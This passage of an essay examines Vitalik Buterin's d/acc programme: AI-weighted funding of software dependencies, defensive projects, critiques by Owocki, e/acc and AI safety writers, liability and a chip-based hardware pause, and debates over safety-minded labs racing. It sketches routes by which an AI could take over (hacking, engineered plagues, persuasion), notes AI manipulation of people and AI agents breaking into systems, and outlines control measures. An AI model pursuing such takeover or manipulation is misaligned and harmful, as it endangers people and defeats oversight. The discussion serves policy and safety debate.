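5. The combined estimates determine who gets the money. Suppose the app earns $1,000 and owes 40% of its credit to the encryption library, which owes a quarter of its own to the arithmetic library. The arithmetic library gets $100.

In the fourth step, suppose a juror decides that one library contributed twice as much as another, which gives it 67% of the credit they share. If one AI model estimated 75% and a second estimated 50%, giving the first two-thirds of the weight and the second one-third reproduces the juror's answer. In a real round, one set of weights has to fit all the jurors' answers at once, and it then determines the credit for thousands of links that no juror looked at.

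Buterin describes the AI models as the engine and the humans as the steering wheel. The competition between models reduces the influence of any one company's AI, and the small number of human judgements leaves fewer chances for corruption. But the weights reward agreement with the jury, so if the jurors all undervalue some kind of work, the models that also undervalue it will do best.

The method also suits software better than most of what d/acc supporters want to build. Code usually comes with a list of the other code it needs, so much of the graph already exists, but there is no such list for an air filter or a vaccine. And because the graph records past contributions, it holds little information about a defence that nobody has built yet.

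### Four projects

Varro, which Balvi supports, makes sensors that detect pathogens in the air. Such sensors are important to Buterin's plans. In the 2042 he imagines, people carry air testers, and an outbreak dies out because about 60% of them put on a mask when the tester beeps and stay at home if they test positive. Gitcoin's map lists Varro as an example of deployed technology but doesn't include figures for how often the sensors miss a virus or raise a false alarm. Those figures matter because people will soon ignore a device that keeps raising false alarms.

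Openwater, the imaging company from the d/acc days, is another Balvi grantee, though it's less obvious what its device defends anyone against. Buterin argues that the tools for surviving and for thriving are often the same. Cheap imaging could help to treat the tiny blood clots and lingering virus that he connects with Long Covid, and could also serve brain-computer interfaces. That makes Openwater reasonable to fund, but it also broadens "defence" to include most of medicine.

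Defence projects with paying customers can also raise venture capital, as Asymmetric Security did. Founded in 2025, the company uses AI to investigate break-ins to companies' computers. SecurityWeek's *Asymmetric Security Emerges From Stealth With $4.2 Million in Funding* reported that Susa Ventures led the round. MEXC's *Asymmetric Security Launches with $4.2M to Shrink Cyber Forensic Costs by 10x* names Clifford among the individual investors. The company is in the Entrepreneurs First portfolio, but it isn't clear whether it has any connection with the 2024 cohort.

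Claims about the company's product vary. MEXC promises costs ten times lower in its headline, while Entrepreneurs First says the company investigates email fraud at half the price of its rivals. Co-founder Zainab Ali Majid has also spoken under the def/acc label. *HackTalk with Zainab Majid*, part of the November 2025 hackathon, was announced as a talk on protecting the trained parameters of advanced AI models from theft. The company sells its service to businesses that have already been attacked, so they have a reason to pay for it whether or not they care about d/acc.

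Exona, which is developing a way to price the risks of AI models, started with much less. BlueDot Impact gave it £50,000 after an incubator week with seven participants, and says Exona has since raised more and begun hiring. The later funding suggests investors see a market, but doesn't show that anyone can yet price these risks accurately. Exona would probably find more customers if governments adopted Buterin's proposal to make users of AI legally liable for the harm it does, because users would want to know how much they might owe.

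### Owocki's complaint

In April 2026 Owocki called d/acc "a banner without an army". He complained that nobody had mapped the whole field or checked which projects deliver the protection they claim and which are "acceleration wearing a defensive mask". He proposed three tests for a project:

- **Product.** Does the technology work, and can the team deliver it?
- **Theory of change.** If it works, will it actually help defenders, and can it resist being turned to attack?
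- **Business.** Can it support itself, or will it always need gifts?

Ordinary investors leave out the second test. It is hard to apply, as Owocki's own example of deepfake detection shows. He calls such detection "legitimately defensive" and thinks it could support a multi-billion-dollar company, but he warns that a detector could help someone make better deepfakes.

Gitcoin had published its market map five weeks earlier, and Owocki evidently saw it as only a start. The map sorts technologies by whether they are physical or digital and whether they help people survive or thrive. Owocki wanted to add energy as a third dimension. He also wanted two sentences on each entry explaining what attack it defends against and how. He thought a map without these explanations was "decoration".

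The map's directory gives only the names and links of 72 projects, and the one check it mentions is whether the compilers could confirm a project's website. Only four projects deal with disease or medicine, and dozens are blockchain companies and protocols. Gitcoin acknowledges that physical defences lag behind digital ones. The directory also includes the government land registries of Dubai and Rwanda. State databases are an odd choice for a movement that wants defences without central control, although a reliable registry may well protect owners from fraud.

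Owocki proposes venture capital for companies with clear revenue, philanthropy for public goods, and mixed funding for projects that need donations before they can earn money. Projects that already work would get more capital to grow. He warns that relying on a single funder makes a defensive technology fragile in the way d/acc is supposed to prevent. But he wants the Ethereum ecosystem to be the main funder, partly because d/acc is Buterin's "central philosophical commitment". If Buterin lost interest, or the price of Ethereum's currency collapsed, many projects could lose their funding at the same time.

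Owocki wants the vetting done by one body that understands both the threats and how to fund defences against them, and writes that "nobody else is positioned to do this". The description fits Gitcoin, which published his article and would then be judging a field that includes its own work.

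## Objections from e/acc advocates and AI safety writers

Owocki wants to strengthen d/acc with better vetting and more money, but other critics doubt it would work even with those changes. Advocates of e/acc object to holding back any AI development. Many AI safety writers worry instead that defences will come too late unless someone also slows AI down.

### Buterin against Verdon

In March 2026 Buterin debated the e/acc founder Verdon on a podcast run by a16z crypto, the cryptocurrency arm of Andreessen's investment firm. Eddy Lazzarin, a16z crypto's chief technology officer, and Shaw Walters, founder of the AI agent company Eliza Labs, joined them. The setting was hardly neutral, since Lazzarin has also recorded an episode for the firm called "The Case Against an AI Pause", and Verdon runs Extropic, which designs AI chips.

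One question in a16z's *Who Controls AI Acceleration?* (2026) was whether AI progress "can or should be steered". Buterin partly shares e/acc advocates' doubt that it can be, because he thinks that whoever cheats on a general slowdown gets ahead. But d/acc mostly steers by building some technologies sooner, which is easier than holding other technologies back because it doesn't require anyone's agreement. A donor can pay for air filters whether or not rival countries do the same. Buterin's example of solar power suggests that this kind of steering works.

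Whether anyone should slow AI down depends partly on who would control the slowdown, and this worry extends beyond e/acc. The pseudonymous blogger tetraspace, in *Alignment to Evil*, expects that governments would set up any shutdown of progress towards superintelligence and decide how it ended. Tetraspace also worries that authoritarians could capture the project that used the extra time, and that the result might be a dystopia. The AI researcher Katja Grace (2026), in *Live disagreements with people around me*, thinks people worry far too much about stopping AI for too long, because nobody will forget about the technology if it is as good as its supporters believe. Grace's argument is a good response to the fear of a permanent halt, but not to tetraspace's fear about who holds power when work resumes.

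Coinlive reported that Buterin thought artificial general intelligence (AGI), or AI that matches people at nearly every intellectual task, would be safer if it arrived in eight years rather than four. He considered a four-year delay worthwhile but a 400-year delay unacceptable.

Rough arithmetic supports both judgements. About 60 million people die each year. If AGI would prevent all of those deaths from the day it arrived, an assumption generous to e/acc, a four-year delay would mean 240 million deaths. A catastrophe that killed everyone would mean about 8 billion, so the delay would be worth it if it cut the risk of catastrophe by more than three percentage points. On the same assumption, a 400-year delay would mean 24 billion deaths, which no reduction in risk could outweigh unless one also counts future generations.

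Whether four extra years would cut the risk by that much depends on how people used them. Buterin argued that raw computing power can't speed up the kinds of progress that take account of people and their circumstances. He pointed to American cities where some people build advanced technology while others are homeless. But he also questioned whether humanity can choose the eight-year path. The e/acc side is strongest on this point, because a safer schedule is little use if nobody can keep to it.

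Buterin and Jezos seem to agree most about openness. a16z crypto's *Vitalik Buterin vs Beff Jezos* lists "the importance of open source and decentralization" as a subject, and they spent about 18 minutes on open-source software, open hardware and AI that runs on people's own machines. This agreement doesn't resolve their main dispute, because someone can want every household to own a powerful AI without caring whether defence advances faster than attack.

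### Whether defence can arrive in time

Buterin wrote in 2025 that the most compelling argument against his original essay came from the AI safety community. As he retold it, d/acc would be a fine plan if strong AI were half a century away. But AGI looks about three years away and superintelligence another three after that, so people also have to "slow down the bad", even if the necessary regulations upset the powerful. Other writers supply a further premise, that some threats have no good defence. The full argument runs:

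1. Superintelligence may arrive within a few years.
2. Defences take longer than that to build and adopt.
3. Some threats have no adequate defence, however long people work on one.
4. Therefore people must slow dangerous AI development itself.

The first premise has become easier to believe since 2025. In *Contra Scott on SURA*, Buterin (2026) writes that AI meant chatbots in 2024 and was proving the Riemann hypothesis in 2026. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien, 2026), an update to the book of that name, lists several security events from the same year. By March, Anthropic's Mythos model could hack as well as a nation state. In April, the company announced Project Glasswing to try to head off a cybersecurity crisis. By July, AI agents from OpenAI were breaking into other companies' systems.

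In *Three Points About AI Safety*, a newsletter post sponsored by the AI company Mechanize, Nicholas Decker (2026) sees no realistic path to AI killing everyone for at least three years. This is little reassurance, because the defences are far from ready and three years is a short time to refit the world's buildings and computer networks.

Buterin's own success story illustrates the second premise. He imagines a pandemic in 2042, about eleven years after superintelligence would arrive on the critics' timeline, in which widespread air filtering slows the virus before anyone's tester detects it. He replies that AI helps defenders too. Software is much easier to write than it was, and engineers are getting better at formal verification, which proves mathematically that a program does what it should. This probably speeds up building defences more than adopting them, because someone still has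 to fit the filters and install the updates.

On the third premise, Nielsen had already raised the possibility of recipes for ruin that nobody can defend against once people know them. *Wei Dai's Shortform* suggests other problems that people may be unable to solve without a pause of several decades. For example, defending people against manipulation by AI may require "metaphilosophy", roughly an understanding of what makes philosophical reasoning sound. Community Notes can correct a false claim about a flood or an election, but it is much less useful against an AI that argues for a wrong conclusion better than any human could.

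Buterin answers by asking how an AI would take over the world and matching a defence to each route: cyber-defence if it hacks computers, biological defence if it makes a plague, and information defence if it persuades people to trust it or to distrust each other. These are sensible priorities, but the list covers only routes that people have already thought of. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI #197*, a weekly review of AI news, warned that AI will gain abilities nobody considered in advance, and that anyone who offers a fixed list of what it will do starts from "a bad premise". Mowshowitz wasn't discussing d/acc, but the warning applies to it.

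Dai also raises the possibility that AGI, or the economy that follows it, may favour concentrated power so strongly that no good remedy exists. This would threaten d/acc's goal of decentralisation. Rulers and employers have always needed the cooperation of many people, which has limited what they could do. If AI systems can replace most workers and soldiers, that limit disappears. Natural defences like the Swiss mountains that Buterin admires wouldn't prevent this. Good vaccines and secure computers might then keep everyone alive, but under the control of whoever owns the most machines.

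### Liability and the hardware pause

Buterin answered the safety critics without disputing their timeline. He assumed that superintelligence might be five years away and asked what regulation he would then support.

Buterin was wary of rules that fit only the current technology. SB-1047, a proposed California law, would have applied mainly to models that cost more than $100 million to train. He defended it against the charge that it threatened open-source AI, but thought the threshold was already out of date. The Chinese company DeepSeek had trained a leading model for a reported $6 million, and developers were shifting their spending from training models to running them. He also thought that militaries were the most likely source of a catastrophe, and governments usually exempt their own militaries from such rules.

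His first proposal was legal liability, starting with users because they decide what an AI does. Fear of a lawsuit would push them towards tools that follow instructions closely and away from systems that act on their own. Some users couldn't pay for a disaster, so he would also hold developers and the companies that offer AI as a service liable. More unusually, he suggested making the owners of any equipment that an AI takes over liable for the harm it then does, which would give hospitals and laboratories, for example, a strong reason to secure their computers.

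Liability suits d/acc well because it pays for defence without anyone choosing which defences to fund. But it works through the fear of having to pay damages, and nobody can pay more than they own. In a catastrophe that kills everyone, there would also be no victims left to sue. Liability is therefore best at preventing medium-sized disasters, and Buterin admits that it wouldn't restrain militaries.

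If liability wasn't enough, Buterin would want the ability to cut the world's available computing power by 90–99% for one or two years. Manufacturers would put a trusted chip in industrial AI hardware but not in consumer devices. Each week, three major international bodies, at least one of them with no military ties, would have to sign for the hardware to keep running. If any of them refused, all the machines would stop. The signatures wouldn't be specific to any machine, so the bodies couldn't keep one company's computers running and switch off another's.

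This design answers part of tetraspace's worry, because no government could use the pause to keep only its own AI project going. It also gives each of the three bodies a veto over most of the world's AI, which is a lot of central control for d/acc. The pause button is itself a defence that takes years to install, because it works only on hardware made with the chip. A government that wanted to use it in 2030 would need manufacturers to start including the chip well before then.

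Buterin calls both proposals stopgaps. He thinks a laptop will probably be able to do in five years whatever a supercomputer can do today. A pause is meant to allow time to build defences, and he thinks a year of work with wartime urgency could achieve as much as a century of complacent work.

Buterin concedes most of the critics' point in these replies. He accepts that if superintelligence is near, building good things faster isn't enough. He would support a hardware pause only if he became convinced that liability was too weak, and he doesn't concede that slowing down could be sufficient by itself. Dai's pause of several decades would be much harder to sustain than Buterin's, because cheaper hardware would keep undermining it.

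### Should safety-minded companies race ahead?

Buterin had also rejected the AI analyst Leopold Aschenbrenner's plan for the United States to race to a decisive lead and then make China accept limits on its AI. He thought the plan could combine the dangers of a race with those of central control. In November 2026 he had a similar argument with the blogger Scott Alexander.

Alexander started the debate with *Against SURA*, a post on LessWrong. SURA stands for "Stop Unilaterally, Raise Awareness", his name for the view that safety-minded companies and countries should stop developing advanced AI even if their rivals continue, and that worried employees should resign. Mowshowitz (2026) summarises the argument in *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*. Alexander's first choice, "Plan A", is a worldwide pause. He thinks it will probably fail, and that many of humanity's chances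 then depend on "Plan C", in which companies that take safety seriously stay ahead. He argues that Plan C will fail too if those companies stop and their best people leave.

As Buterin describes Plan C, the safety-minded companies first widen their lead. When AI is about to become dangerously superintelligent, they agree on a pause among themselves and put all their effort into making one AI safe. They release it just before less careful companies catch up.

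The length of the lead is therefore crucial. Decker agrees with Alexander because safety measures take time and money that only a company with a lead can spare. But CA23 (2026), in *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy*, expects Anthropic's lead to end up under a month. If that's right, Plan C would allow weeks for work that could take one or two years under Buterin's hardware pause.

A company could also pause temporarily. In *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, the AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving (2026) describes a company that halts its work on more capable AI, moves staff to safety and products, and invites others to follow. If nobody does, it resumes. The company would lose some of its lead but not all of it. Irving admits that it would have to judge from ambiguous evidence whether its pause was working, and that companies rarely act on such evidence.

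Buterin's reply of 28 November is mainly about ethics. He quotes an old essay by Alexander that recommends "asymmetric" weapons, such as logical argument rather than violence, which work better for the good side than for the bad. Buterin argues that racing to build superintelligence fails this test because anyone who believes they are the good side can do it. He thinks the plan became attractive because the intellectual circles around AI in the San Francisco Bay Area have shifted from seeking large coalitions to trusting small ones.

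He also objected on practical grounds. EconoTimes' *Buterin Says Closed AI Race Could Put Global Power in Few Hands* (2026) reported his argument that if several laboratories adopt Plan C, each may treat the others' speed or weaker safeguards as a threat, turning a plan to win the race safely into another race. Countries outside the leading group would depend on a few companies and have no enforceable claim to a share of the benefits.

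Instead of Plan C, Buterin wants to distribute defensive AI tools widely enough that no organisation has a decisive advantage. He also suggested a "transparent sandbox", which would physically split a model's trained parameters among several jurisdictions so that no organisation could control the whole model. He listed SURA as one option for employees who find their work too dangerous, alongside moving to purely beneficial work or leaving quietly.

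EconoTimes' *Vitalik Buterin Calls for AI Safeguards Beyond One Company* (2026) adds that Buterin defended some open-weight laboratories in China and elsewhere, arguing that models anyone can download reduce the closed companies' advantage and give more people access to defensive tools. This part of his position is the hardest to reconcile with his earlier one. Attackers can download the same models, and nobody can recall them. Open-weight models also shorten the lead that Plan C needs. Buterin may count that as a benefit, but Alexander certainly wouldn't. A hardware pause would still limit how many copies people could run in data centres, but it wouldn't limit what they ran at home.

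Alexander replied on X, and *Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race* (Pace, 2026) quotes part of the reply. Alexander repeats that he wants a mutual pause first, and accepts that the safety-minded companies might fail to agree on one. But he doesn't think that failure would oblige the better side to surrender. He thinks war is evil, but still wouldn't ask Ukrainian soldiers to desert. He wants nuclear disarmament, but not by one country while its enemies keep their weapons.

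Ben Pace answers with analogies of his own. In one, drug cartels are arming to overthrow the Mexican government, and a group of citizens arms itself to do so first, promising to restore democracy afterwards. Pace asks whether a government that stopped one group should reward the other. In another, a safety company starts building a doomsday device because its staff are more upstanding than its competitor's.

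Both sets of analogies assume the point in dispute. A Ukrainian victory wouldn't endanger the people Ukraine is defending, whereas a doomsday device would kill its builder's friends too. Which comparison fits depends on how likely a careful company is to make superintelligence safe under pressure. If its chances are much better than its rivals', Alexander has a strong case for helping it. If all of them would probably fail, it hardly matters who wins, and Pace is right. Mowshowitz takes the second possibility seriously but isn't fully convinced of it. He expects moderate versions of SURA to do Plan C little harm and perhaps some good.

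### The cryptography warning

A real case came up within days of Buterin's reply. Mowshowitz reported that by 3 December 2026 the US government and eight companies, including Amazon, Apple, Google and Microsoft, were urging a rapid switch to newer encryption. Two of the eight, Anthropic and OpenAI, gave more detail on 5 December in *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography*. While testing unreleased models, each had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They had told the US government first. They named no algorithms, withheld their methods and saw no immediate threat to the public.

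The weaknesses do not affect the post-quantum standards, newer forms of encryption that the US government published in 2024 to resist future quantum computers. This is a success for differential development, since cryptographers built the protection in public, for everyone to use, years before anyone needed it. They were also lucky that a defence against one threat also worked against another.

Adoption was slower. More than two years after the standards came out, Anthropic and OpenAI hadn't finished switching to them and had to bring their own deadline forward to the first half of 2027. This supports the safety critics' second premise even in a favourable case, where the defence is free software and the companies adopting it are among the richest in the world.

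The switch may be even harder for decentralized systems. A large company can update its own servers, but the privacy service Tornado Cash has a core that its designers made unchangeable so that no one could interfere with it.

Alexander's side can point out that the leading companies warned defenders instead of attacking. If the same ability had appeared first in an open-weight model, criminals could have used it immediately. Mowshowitz similarly wrote, when reporting the first warnings, that some new AI abilities could have terrifying consequences, especially if closed American models didn't have a large lead.

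But Buterin would object to the order in which people received the warning. The US government heard first, and its National Security Agency breaks codes as well as protecting them. The Record (2026) reported in *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat* that Britain's cybersecurity agency confirmed the discovery after the Americans briefed it. Most other governments, and the volunteers who maintain much of the world's open-source encryption, had to act without knowing which algorithms were weak. Secrecy probably protected them from attackers, but it also forced them to trust two companies and a foreign government.

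Neither company could have kept the discovery to itself for long. Two laboratories found such weaknesses independently at about the same time, so a third may soon find them too.
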